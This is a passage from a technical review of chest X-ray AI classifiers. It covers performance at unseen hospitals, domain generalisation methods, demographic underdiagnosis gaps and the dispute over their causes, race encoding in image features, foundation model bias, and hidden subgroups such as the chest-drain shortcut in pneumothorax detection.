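| MedKLIP (vision-language) | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| ResNet | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
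| DenseNet | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| CheXzero, BioViL-T and PsPG (vision-language) | 0.70–0.75 | 0.22–0.24 | 0.64–0.77 | 0.43–0.53 |
| X-Raydar | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The best models scored higher in China, but the two sets of tasks differ, so the table does not show that they improved there. The findings were probably also more common in the Chinese test sets, which would raise AUPRC. Even X-Raydar, which ranked patients worse than chance in China, had a higher AUPRC there than on the public data.

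Comparisons between models on the same patients are more reliable. MAVL and MedKLIP led on both the public and Chinese data, while the other three vision-language models fell behind ResNet and DenseNet in China. Text-based pretraining therefore does not guarantee good performance at a new hospital. ResNet and DenseNet also switched order by AUROC between the public and Chinese data, so a developer could not have relied on the public scores to choose between them.

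### Training on several hospitals to work at an unseen one

Domain generalisation means using data from several hospitals to train a classifier for hospitals that supplied none. If R_e(f) is the average loss of classifier f at hospital e, the aim is to minimise

max R_e(f) over all hospitals e

The worst-case loss over hospitals resembles the worst-group loss, but the maximum also covers hospitals from which the developer has no data. Researchers therefore leave one hospital out of training and test on it.

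Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, trained on images from Boston and Stanford and used the hospital in Alicante as the unseen one. They compared ordinary training with seven alternatives:

- GroupDRO, introduced earlier, here treats each hospital as a group.
- VREx and RVP penalise differences in loss between hospitals, measured by the variance and the standard deviation.
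- IRM looks for image features from which the same final layer predicts best at every hospital.
- IGA looks for features that leave no remaining link between hospital and label.
- CORAL makes the averages and correlations of the features match across hospitals.
- MLDG adapts a technique for learning from many related tasks.

They chose each method's settings on held-out patients from the two training hospitals, and repeated the whole procedure five times. The AUROCs in Alicante were:

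| Training | Eight labels | Pneumonia only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.862 | 0.718 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.725 |
| IRM | 0.857 | 0.711 |
| VREx | 0.846 | 0.719 |
| RVP | 0.847 | 0.727 |
| IGA | 0.794 | 0.639 |
| CORAL | 0.855 | 0.756 |
| MLDG | 0.803 | 0.600 |
| Ordinary, on Alicante images | 0.894 | 0.841 |

No method consistently beat ordinary training. CORAL's AUROC for pneumonia was 0.038 higher than that of ordinary training, but this difference was smaller than the standard deviation of ordinary training across the five repeats (0.053). Training on Alicante's own images raised AUROC for pneumonia by 0.123. Data from only two training hospitals provide little evidence about which features stay the same at other hospitals.

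Zhang and colleagues also created an extreme shortcut in intensive care records from different US regions. They added a copy of the outcome that was wrong for 0% to 20% of patients in the training regions but for 90% in the test region. Ordinary training scored an AUROC of 0.305 in the test region and the best alternative scored 0.400, both worse than guessing. When the researchers instead chose the settings on a separate region where the copy was wrong half the time, ordinary training reached 0.678 and the best alternative 0.733. Choosing settings on this extra region helped far more than changing the training method, but they had deliberately set its error rate between those of the training and test regions. In the X-ray experiment, choosing the settings on NIH images did not improve ordinary training.

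Some newer methods have done better. *CIV-DG* (Bai, Su and Nie, 2026) introduces one that penalises a classifier if, among patients of similar age and the same sex, its errors can be predicted from the hospital. Each of three collections (NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR) served in turn as the unseen hospital. Average AUROC was 80.1% with ordinary training, 82.6% to 83.1% with three existing methods, and 84.2% with the new method. The new method also reduced the difference in error rates between demographic groups from 12.5 to 6.8 percentage points.

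That penalty assumes the hospital affects the image but does not directly affect the label, which is doubtful when hospitals' reports and labelling software differ. The classifiers build on MedCLIP, a network pretrained on medical images. If some of those images came from the left-out hospital, the test was not fully external.

Another approach is to train first on unlabelled images from several hospitals. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction* (Bouaziz and Chebouba, 2026) did this with NIH and Stanford images, then trained a pneumonia classifier on NIH labels. On the RSNA challenge images, AUROC rose from 0.674 to 0.780. Removing some of the hospital signal from the features gave an AUROC of 0.724, with wide variation between runs. But the RSNA images are a relabelled part of the NIH collection, so they do not represent an unseen hospital. The classifier was not trained on Stanford labels,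 but the Stanford test set had only eight pneumonia cases.

The Alicante results suggest that using images from the new hospital is a more dependable remedy. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), which describes a system for a network of Thai hospitals, likewise credits local adaptation with closing much of the gap in earlier work on Thai patients.

### Whether fairness carries over

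The 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, most of whom had also worked on the 2023 benchmark, tested whether a model with equal error rates across demographic groups at the hospital that supplied its training data keeps them equal elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering every combination of four tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and race with sex), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. They then tested the models on CheXpert, NIH, PadChest, VinDr-CXR and SIIM, a smaller collection that, like the NIH's, comes from Bethesda, Maryland.

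The team first measured how much demographic information each model encodes. They predicted each patient's demographic group from the values in the network's second-to-last layer, as Compton and colleagues had done for hospitals. Models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger fairness gaps, defined as the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients the model misses. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the "No Finding" task, 0.71 for race in the effusion task and 0.59 for sex in the pneumothorax task.

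Yang and colleagues point out that a network can encode age without relying on it, as with the hospital signal. But training methods that target such shortcuts did reduce the gaps on data from the same source as the training data. With ordinary training, the miss rate for an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. GroupDRO and a method called DANN could close this gap with little loss of AUROC. DANN trains a second network to identify the patient's group from the features, and trains the main network to prevent this. For the "No Finding" task, however, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration.

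In all 16 combinations of task and attribute, models with higher AUROC at the training hospitals also tended to have higher AUROC at external hospitals. Fairness at external hospitals was much less predictable. The correlation between the fairness gaps at training and external hospitals was 0.98 for effusion and age, but it was positive and below 0.5 in three of the 16 combinations and negative in five. In those five, models that were fairer at the training hospitals tended to be less fair at external ones.

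The reason is that a move can affect one group more than another. For groups 1 and 2, the new gap is

new gap = home gap + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate)

A model trained on CheXpert for the "No Finding" task mislabeled ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate on CheXpert. On MIMIC-CXR, this rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which created a gap of about 3 points. Equal error rates at the training hospital did not prevent this gap because they don't measure how each group's images or diseases will differ at another hospital.

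Yang and colleagues then asked which model a developer should choose using home data alone. They considered only models with a satisfactory AUROC and compared eight selection rules over 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute. For each rule, they measured how much the chosen model's external fairness gap exceeded that of the fairest available model. Choosing the model from which demographic groups were hardest to predict gave smaller external gaps, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest home gap. Among the training methods, DANN transferred best.

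The paper's p-values for these comparisons, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, overstate the certainty. A rank test on 42 results per rule cannot produce a value that small, so the tests probably used the 1,000 resamples of those results. The 42 combinations also share patients and models. CheXpert is the only external dataset that records race, so the evidence on race comes from a single new hospital. The rule is still easy to apply, but removing demographic information can do harm where an attribute such as sex is a cause of the disease.

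### Groups that an external average hides

A small group hardly affects the average at an external hospital either. Suppose a classifier detects 85% of pneumonia cases in adults and 50% in children. If a tenth of the pneumonia patients are children, overall sensitivity is 81.5%, which looks like an ordinary small drop in performance.

Classifiers trained on adults perform much worse on children. Xu and colleagues tested their eight models on pneumonia in adults and children in Nanjing. Average AUROC was 0.81 for adults and 0.57 for children, and even MAVL fell from 0.95 to 0.81. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) adapted eight networks to VinDr-CXR's adult images and tested them on children's X-rays from another collection. AUROC fell by more than 10 percentage points for every network, and the best score was about 92% on adults and about 78% on children. The networks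 that did best on adults did not always lose the least. Labelling may explain part of the fall, because only one radiologist labelled each child's image.

Many external test sets are too small or poorly documented to reveal such failures. The Stanford set that Chapagai and colleagues used has only 16 patients with a collapsed lung. At a sensitivity of 50%, the 95% interval for all 16 is about ±25 percentage points, and it would be wider for subgroups defined by sex or age. The Hanoi set is larger, but only 1,254 of its 3,000 images have a recorded sex and only 468 have a recorded age.

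## Missed diagnoses by sex, race, age and insurance

In datasets that record sex, age or race, classifiers label ill patients healthy more often in some groups than in others. Researchers have found such gaps repeatedly but disagree about the cause. The cause determines whether a new threshold, more data or new labels would help.

### The 2021 underdiagnosis study

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH images and a combination of all three (707,626 images). For each dataset they averaged the results of five networks with different random seeds. They used the "No Finding" label to measure the underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients whom the classifier classifies as healthy. They applied one threshold to all patients, the one with the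 best F1 score.

They chose to measure missed diagnoses because software might be used for triage, to decide which patients a doctor sees first. A patient given the wrong diagnosis still sees a doctor, who may correct it, but a sick patient whom the classifier labels healthy goes to the back of the queue.

| Dataset | Sex with the higher underdiagnosis rate | Age group with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
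| MIMIC-CXR | women | 0–20 |
| CheXpert | women | 20–40 |
| NIH | men | over 80 |
| All three combined | women | 0–20 |

Only MIMIC-CXR included race and insurance. In that dataset, rates of missed diagnosis were higher for Black and Hispanic patients and for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. About 100,000 of the X-rays had neither race nor insurance data, because the hospital recorded them only for patients admitted to intensive care. The team left out patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, because their results would largely reflect age.

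Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had a higher rate of missed diagnoses than patients who belonged to only one. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and the rates were highest among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

The NIH results show the opposite pattern, but they are weak evidence about the oldest patients. If the NIH test set has the same age mix as the whole collection, about 64 of its images show people over 80. The team counted 37 "No Finding" images among them, which leaves about 27 with disease. With 27 images, a missed-diagnosis rate of 50% would have a 95% interval of about ±19 percentage points. The NIH hospital also admits only patients whose illness it is studying, and its "No Finding" label is based on a different list of diseases.

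Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also checked whether the classifiers were simply less accurate for some groups, which should make both kinds of error more common in those groups. In the groups where the classifiers called more ill patients healthy, they called fewer healthy patients ill. The team concluded that the classifiers lean towards "healthy" for these groups. This pattern rules out random noise as the main cause, but a uniform shift in a group's scores, as in the earlier threshold example, would also produce it.

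### The dispute over prevalence and labels

*Nature Medicine* published two critical comments and a reply from the original team in 2022. In one comment, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) pointed out that the proportion of healthy patients differs between groups. On CheXpert, 7% of White women over 40 have the "No Finding" label, compared with 9% of Asian and Black women over 40. Among women under 40, the figures are 15% for White, 14% for Asian and 21% for Black women. They argued that unequal error rates are to be expected when the same threshold is used for everybody.

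An invented example shows how large the effect described earlier for two hospitals can be between age groups. Suppose 8% of older patients and 16% of younger ones are healthy. The images are equally informative in both groups (AUROC 0.86), and the classifier's outputs are correct probabilities for each group. It labels a patient healthy if the probability of "No Finding" is above 9%.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
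|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 8% | 16% |
| Ill patients called healthy | 20% | 37% |
| Healthy patients called ill | 26% | 12% |
| Share of patients called healthy who are ill | 75% | 69% |

This classifier's underdiagnosis rate is almost twice as high for younger patients, even though it has learned nothing false about any group. The second error is more common among older patients, as in the 2021 study. The last row also matches the finding by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues that a "No Finding" prediction was more trustworthy for women than for men and for younger patients than for older ones.

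The three error rates cannot all be equal when groups differ in how many members are healthy. If π is the healthy share of a group, u its underdiagnosis rate and o the share of healthy patients called ill, then among the patients called healthy

ill / healthy = [(1 − π) / π] × [u / (1 − o)]

The left-hand side must therefore differ between two groups with the same u and o but different π, unless the classifier never calls an ill patient healthy.

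Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued in the 2021 paper that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even where disease rates differ, because an ill patient who is missed still goes without care. They acknowledged that separate thresholds for each group could equalise these rates, but warned that the share of healthy patients called ill might then differ widely between groups. In the example above, a higher threshold for younger patients would lower their underdiagnosis rate to 20% but raise the share of healthy younger patients called ill from 12% to 26%.

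This part of the dispute is partly about values, because both sides can accept the numbers in the table and still disagree about whether a hospital should use that classifier. The cause of a gap still matters in practice. Bernhardt and colleagues say that resampling, reweighting or new thresholds can correct gaps due to prevalence or the mix of patients, while gaps due to biased labels require new labels.

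Bernhardt and colleagues' second objection is that a random split into training and test images cannot show whether a classifier has learned the doctors' bias, because the test labels contain the same bias. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients in one group are ill, but doctors miss the disease in a fifth of them and report "No Finding", so only 640 have a disease label. A perfect classifier would identify all 800 and seem to raise 160 false alarms, while a classifier that copied the doctors' mistakes exactly would get a perfect score.

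Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues agree that the labels may carry doctors' biases, and cite evidence that doctors underdiagnose chronic lung disease in Black patients. They claim that the classifiers amplify this bias by also missing patients whom the doctors did diagnose. The example is compatible with this claim, because a classifier that has learned to call a faint shadow healthy in one group will also call some patients healthy whose doctors noticed the shadow. The measured rate would then understate the harm, because it leaves out the 160 patients whom the doctors missed. But a higher measured rate is not enough to distinguish this amplification from the effect of prevalence.

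The other comment, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), concerns confounding, which occurs when a third factor differs between the groups and also affects the error rate. Age is an obvious candidate. Black patients in these datasets are younger on average, and younger patients have higher underdiagnosis rates, so age could explain part of a gap between races.

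### When a gap means a worse classifier

Small causal diagrams help show which of these explanations predict unequal scores. Pfohl and colleagues draw an arrow from each cause to its effect and a double-headed arrow between two things linked by unrecorded causes. Disease causes the signs seen on an X-ray, so the basic diagram is disease → image. The patient's group can be linked to either the disease or the image.

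| Diagram | What differs between groups | Error rates of a classifier that sees only the image |
|---|---|---|
| group ↔ disease → image | how common the disease is | equal |
| disease → image ↔ group | how the disease or the body looks on the image | generally unequal |
| group linked to both disease and image | both | generally unequal |

A difference in prevalence alone (first row) leaves both error rates unchanged, just as it does at a new hospital that differs only in its disease rate. Prevalence affects the error rates only if the image also reveals the group. The images in the prevalence example did reveal age, since the classifier had to recognise it to give correct probabilities for each age group.

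The second diagram covers cases where the same disease looks different or sits behind different anatomy. For example, breast tissue lies over the lower lungs in many women's images.

A developer can check whether a classifier is worse than it should be for some group by comparing the risks of patients with the same score. If patients in one group have a higher risk than those in another at the same score, the classifier does not account for some difference between the groups that would improve its predictions. If their risks are the same, the error rates may be unequal because the groups have different mixes of high- and low-risk patients.

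A classifier could pass this check by giving every patient their group's average risk, but it would be useless for telling ill patients from healthy ones in the same group. The developer therefore also has to check how well the classifier ranks patients within each group.

Another test is to add each patient's group to the classifier's inputs and see whether its predictions improve. Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census data. Adding race and ethnicity improved predictions of who had public health insurance in nearly every group, but barely improved predictions of who earned more than $50,000. The test may show little with X-rays, because a network that can already identify the group from the image gains nothing from the extra input.

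For "No Finding" on MIMIC-CXR, Zhang and colleagues found that the relation between scores and labels did not differ significantly between groups. This is consistent with the groups having different risks, if the labels are equally accurate in every group.

### Race recognition from X-rays

Judy Gichoya of Emory University and colleagues showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) that networks can identify a patient's recorded race from a scan. AuntMinnie's *Potential for racial bias raises concerns for radiology AI* reported that radiologists cannot do this, and that the networks could do it across several types of scan and parts of the body. Nobody had identified which image features the networks use.

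Gichoya and colleagues also tested networks trained only to detect disease. They trained a new last layer to predict race from each network's features, much as Compton and colleagues did for hospitals. The new layers could predict race, and Gichoya and colleagues concluded that disease classifiers probably pick up racial cues and use them in their decisions.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues repeated the test on CheXpert with networks that could not have learned about race in this way (*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, 2021). The table gives the AUROC for recognising each racial group.

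| Network under the new last layer | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network was trained on photographs and no X-rays, yet its features worked as well as those of the disease classifiers. As with the hospital signal, the test therefore shows only that the features retain the information.

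A network can encode a patient's race without using it to predict disease, because its last layer computes a weighted sum of features. If h is the list of feature values for an image, the disease score is w·h, where w is a set of weights. The new layer predicts race from h using different weights, v. If the differences in h between racial groups cancel out in w·h, race has no effect on the disease score, even if v·h predicts race accurately.

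To look for such an effect, Glocker and colleagues trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. This might have improved disease detection if race and sex were useful for it, but AUROC on CheXpert was 0.86 for both "No Finding" and pleural effusion, against 0.87 for the network trained on disease alone. The lack of improvement is not easily explained by the original network already using race, because it had extracted much less of the available information about race. The joint network's AUROC for recognising race was about 0.17 higher than the test had achieved with the original network's features.

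They also examined the directions in which the feature values vary most. The main direction in the original network separated ill patients from healthy ones. There was no visible pattern by sex or race along it, but younger patients were closer to "No Finding". The scores for pleural effusion were shifted for Black patients. The team acknowledged that this kind of inspection could easily miss weak effects, so the results are evidence that the network does not rely heavily on race, but they do not rule out some use.

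### Comparing patients of the same age

Glocker and colleagues then tested whether the racial gaps came from the make-up of the test set. They set the threshold so that the classifier would label 20% of all ill patients "No Finding". At that threshold, it gave this label to 23% of ill Black patients at Stanford and 25% in Boston, and to 17% of ill Asian patients in Boston.

Black patients were on average 5 to 8 years younger than the others in the Stanford data (CheXpert) and 2 to 5 years younger in the Boston data. The researchers resampled the test sets with replacement so that the racial groups were equal in size and had similar ages and disease rates. The underdiagnosis rate then moved close to 20% in every group, and on CheXpert the gap between groups seemed to disappear.

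The underdiagnosis rate counts only ill patients, so changing the number of healthy ones cannot affect it. The resampling must have reduced the gap by changing the ages or diseases of the ill patients in the test set. A hospital with the original mix of patients would still miss a larger share of its ill Black patients, apparently in large part because they are younger, so the result does not show that the original gap was unreal. The gap between younger and older patients is still unexplained.

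For pleural effusion, by contrast, the threshold that flagged 20% of all patients without an effusion flagged 16% of Black patients without one at Stanford and 15% in Boston. The classifier also caught a smaller share of the effusions that Black patients had. Resampling did not remove this difference. On CheXpert, AUROC was also lower for Black patients, so the classifier was worse at separating those with an effusion from those without one, and moving the threshold would not fix that.

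The team also tested each hospital's patients with the network trained at the other hospital. The racial gaps stayed much the same, although the two training sets differ greatly in patients and disease rates. Glocker and colleagues took this as a sign that the gaps came from the test patients. A bias shared by both training sets could also explain the result. Such a bias is possible because both sets come from US academic hospitals and the same software labelled them.

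### Foundation models

The classifiers in these studies were trained on chest X-rays labeled with diseases. Many developers now adapt a foundation model to their task instead. A foundation model is a large network pretrained on many images, sometimes along with the radiologists' reports. The hope was that more varied data would make these models perform more evenly across patient groups.

In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained three classifiers on features from a foundation model pretrained on over 800,000 X-rays from India and the United States. They tested the classifiers on resampled CheXpert test sets and scored each by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Compared with the average over all groups, this score was 7% to 8% lower for women on "No Finding" and 11% to 12% lower for Black patients on pleural effusion.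 An ordinary network trained on CheXpert performed better overall and had smaller gaps. The foundation model was available only through an interface that returned features, so developers using it could not retrain it to remove the cause of the gaps.

*Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Chavoshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared how well three foundation models (Rad-DINO, CheXagent and one from Google) separated normal from abnormal X-rays, using 1.3 million images. Classifiers trained on the models' features reached an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97 on frontal images, but across all the models and methods, underdiagnosis rates differed between age groups by up to 28 percentage points and overdiagnosis rates by up to 30. Gaps by age were consistently larger than gaps by sex or race. CheXagent had the smallest gaps on average, at about 7 points for each type of error.

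The August 2026 adaptation experiment on MIMIC-CXR by Gupta and colleagues suggests that these gaps are hard to predict from what a model encodes. They compared groups by race, sex and view (whether the image was taken from the front, back or side). Their most complex method of adapting Rad-DINO recognised race with an AUROC of about 0.94, against 0.77 to 0.83 for an intermediate method, but the gaps in disease detection did not consistently grow as methods recognised race better. The complex method recognised race least well, at 0.86 to 0.88, when it used only the network's early layers, and it then had some of the largest gaps. Only the gaps between views shrank fairly steadily as the methods became more complex.

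This seems to conflict with the 2024 study of fairness across hospitals, in which models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps between groups. The studies used different metrics, which may explain the conflict. The 2024 study compared error rates at a threshold, which change if a network that recognises age or race shifts a whole group's scores. Gupta and colleagues compared AUROC within each group, which such a shift doesn't affect.

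### Comparisons with radiologists

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared CheXzero, which learned from Boston X-rays and their reports without disease labels, with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. CheXzero's overall accuracy was similar to the radiologists' or better, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 for three findings. But for all three, the difference in missed findings between groups was larger for CheXzero than for the radiologists, whether patients were grouped by sex, age, race, or race and sex together.

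The comparison has several weaknesses. About 5% of CheXpert images are of Black patients. If the 666 test images are typical, about 36 of them are of Black patients, and only some of those show any given finding. Even if all 36 showed it, the 95% interval around a miss rate of 50% would be about ±16 points. The paper's p-values, as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, overstate the certainty, probably for the same reason as those in the 2024 study. The team did not match CheXzero's overall miss rate to the radiologists' either, and a low overall miss rate leaves little room for a large gap between groups. Other radiologists supplied the reference labels, so a bias common to the profession would not show up as errors by the three being tested.

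The same team's results on MIMIC-CXR come from many more patients. The underdiagnosis rate for "No Finding" was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. As in the 2021 study, Black patients and women also had higher rates, and Black women had even higher rates. On the Spanish PadChest images, which physicians had labeled, 45 of 48 findings had an age gap above 20 points and 31 had a sex gap above 5 points. Some of these figures are unreliable. The largest, a 100-point age gap for breathing tubes in the neck, is based on 163 cases, perhaps few of them in young adults.

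Yang and colleagues also asked three radiologists to guess the sex, age and race of 480 patients from their X-rays. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race. A simple classifier using CheXzero's features had an AUROC of 0.92 for sex, 0.94 for recognising patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for recognising Black patients. CheXzero's features therefore contained the information that the prevalence explanation requires, though the model may not have used it.

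CheXzero, which was trained without disease labels, did not clearly have smaller gaps between patient groups than an ordinary labelled classifier. Its gaps were smaller on Boston test images but generally larger on the other four datasets. Adding the patient's group to the text prompt reduced the gaps for "No Finding" and lung opacity but not for pneumonia.

### Sample size, disease mix, labels and image acquisition

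Classifiers can perform worse for a group that has too few training examples. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues (2020) in which removing one sex's images from the training data often made a classifier worse for that sex. But a shortage of examples cannot be the main reason for the underdiagnosis results. Women supply 48% of the MIMIC-CXR images but are underdiagnosed more often than men. Patients over 80 supply only 7% of the images and those aged 20 to 40 supply 20%, yet classifiers miss disease more often in the younger group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also noted that the smallest combined groups were not consistently the worst.

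The mix of diseases probably matters more. In the 2021 study, the patients whom the classifier wrongly labeled healthy were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion. In the Boston data that Glocker and colleagues used, 27% of White patients' images show an effusion and 31% have the "No Finding" label, compared with 16% and 38% of Black patients' images. Among images with disease, therefore, about 39% of White patients' and 26% of Black patients' show an effusion.

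If a classifier missed 10% of ill patients with an effusion and 30% of those without one, regardless of race, its underdiagnosis rate would be 22% for White patients and 25% for Black patients. These miss rates are invented, but the resulting gap is about half of the 5 points by which the rate for Black patients in Boston exceeded the target. A developer could check for this effect by comparing the groups' underdiagnosis rates for each disease.

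The evidence on whether label accuracy differs between groups is mixed. In the radiologist's check of "No Finding" labels described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy by sex or ethnicity, but with about 200 reports for each combination, the check could have missed a difference of several points. Accuracy was highest for patients aged 18 to 40, partly because more of them are healthy. The check also covered only patients the software labelled as healthy, whereas the underdiagnosis rate depends on those it labelled as ill. A radiologist reading a report also cannot detect a disease that the original doctor failed to mention.

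Outcomes that do not depend on the radiology report can help identify illness missing from the labels. Zhang and colleagues linked the X-rays to hospital records and compared patients for whom the classifier gave the same probability of "No Finding". Patients recorded as "Other" ethnicity were more likely to die in hospital and to stay longer than the rest. Their X-rays may have shown illness that was missing from the labels, although death and length of stay also depend on treatment and on conditions that an X-ray does not show. The team found no similar difference in deaths between Black and White patients.

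Differences in how hospitals take the images have been studied least. Staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, which gives a different view from the standard one, so a group with more bedside images could have different error rates for that reason alone. Glocker and colleagues balanced age and disease across racial groups but not the view. Some patients who need an X-ray also never get one. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ross and colleagues in which Black patients in emergency departments were less likely than White patients to receive a scan, after adjustment for other differences. Patients who never had an X-ray are missing from all of these datasets, so resampling the existing images cannot show how often a classifier would have missed their illness.

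## Patient groups that nobody labelled

A developer can compare error rates by sex, race or hospital because the datasets record these attributes. Other differences between patients matter as much but are not recorded. A hidden subgroup is a set of similar cases that has its own error rate but that no recorded attribute identifies. For example, the label "pneumothorax" covers both patients who have just arrived in an emergency department and patients whom a surgeon treated the day before. A classifier may do well on one group and badly on the other.

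Few fairness studies look beyond demographic attributes. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Of these, 90% defined groups by demographic attributes, 14% by clinical ones such as other illnesses, and 5% by hospital or scanner.

### The chest drain

Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax, which is air that has collected around the lung, by inserting a tube called a drain through the chest wall to let the air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, so a network can learn to predict pneumothorax from it. But patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated, so the software is needed for patients without one, for whom the condition can be fatal.

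*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) is the standard demonstration. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a well-known type of classifier on the NIH images and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then recorded whether a drain was visible for every pneumothorax in the test set. AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

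At a fixed threshold, a gap of that size greatly changes how many cases are caught. If the scores follow bell curves like those in the earlier invented examples, a threshold that flags 5% of patients without a pneumothorax would catch about 71% of pneumothorax cases with a drain and 27% of those without.

The three AUROCs are slightly inconsistent. If both kinds of case are compared with the same negative images, the overall AUROC must be the weighted average of the other two. The team found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases, which gives 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91 instead of 0.87. A share of about 59% would give 0.87. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used other annotators' labels for the same collection and found drains in 50% of men with a pneumothorax and 43% of women. The true share is therefore uncertain, but the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not depend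 on it.

The same thing happened in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021), which tested several classifiers on 3,062 X-rays from a university hospital in Munich. About 75% of the images with a pneumothorax on one side showed a tube, compared with 13% of those without a pneumothorax. The table gives the AUROC for two of the classifiers.

| Training images with a pneumothorax | Cases with a tube | Cases without a tube |
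|---|---|---|
| 4,992, about half with the pneumothorax outlined | 0.767 | 0.601 |
| 3,993, all with the pneumothorax outlined | 0.892 | 0.831 |

Outlines mark where the evidence is in the image, so a tube elsewhere in the chest is less useful to the network. The gap shrank from 0.17 to 0.06, but the second classifier also had cleaner labels and training images from more hospitals, including a few images from the Munich hospital itself. Several authors worked for Siemens Healthineers, and the classifiers were in-house prototypes.

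Two other studies also suggest that software can detect an untreated pneumothorax. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* (2023) excluded all images with drains and still reached AUROCs above 0.94. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial classifier on subgroups that included patients with and without a drain. It reported an AUROC of 0.981 for ordinary pneumothorax and concluded that a comprehensively trained network can avoid hidden stratification in several important subgroups. Most of the paper's authors worked for the company behind the classifier, but Oakden-Rayner was also a co-author.

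Newer kinds of model still use chest drains as a shortcut. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), Sourget and colleagues examined six models trained on images paired with text. All six did better on X-rays with drains, according to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), which also found signs of shortcuts at several layers inside one such model. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model that writes out its reasoning. In one case it wrongly reported a pneumothorax and gave the chest drain as evidence, a mistake a doctor could spot by reading the explanation.

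### How software searches for hidden groups

Hidden subgroups can also arise from sources other than shortcuts. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also had a radiologist divide the fractures by type for a hip fracture classifier with an AUROC of 0.994. Sensitivity was 98% overall but 90% for the 38 subtle fractures and 91% for the 81 fractures of a less common type. In a collection of limb X-rays, AUROC for "abnormal" was 0.98 when the abnormality was metal hardware and 0.76 when it was worn joints, which are harder to see and were often not labelled as abnormal.

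Both of their manual methods have a weakness. Listing the subtypes in advance finds only the groups that someone thought of, and reading through errors finds only the patterns that the reader notices. Subgroup discovery, also called slice discovery, hands the first part of the search to software:

1. A network computes features for each image, so that similar images get similar values. A second program usually reduces the number of features.
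2. The program adds the score that the classifier under test gave to each image.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the images into groups with similar features and similar scores.
4. The developer computes the error rates in each cluster.
5. The developer looks for what the images in the worst clusters have in common, by viewing them or by comparing recorded details with those of all other patients.

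Some methods skip the second step and use only features. Many methods take their features from the classifier under test, but training tends to discard differences that don't help predict the label. As *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out, clustering on those features may therefore miss the differences in image acquisition that cause errors. Features from a separate network avoid this problem but may describe details unrelated to the classifier's mistakes.

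Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple clustering method on the NIH pneumothorax cases. A drain was visible in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. Someone who looked at the two clusters side by side would probably have noticed the difference. The same method found nothing useful in the limb X-rays, where the high-error and low-error clusters had similar shares of images with hardware and with worn joints.

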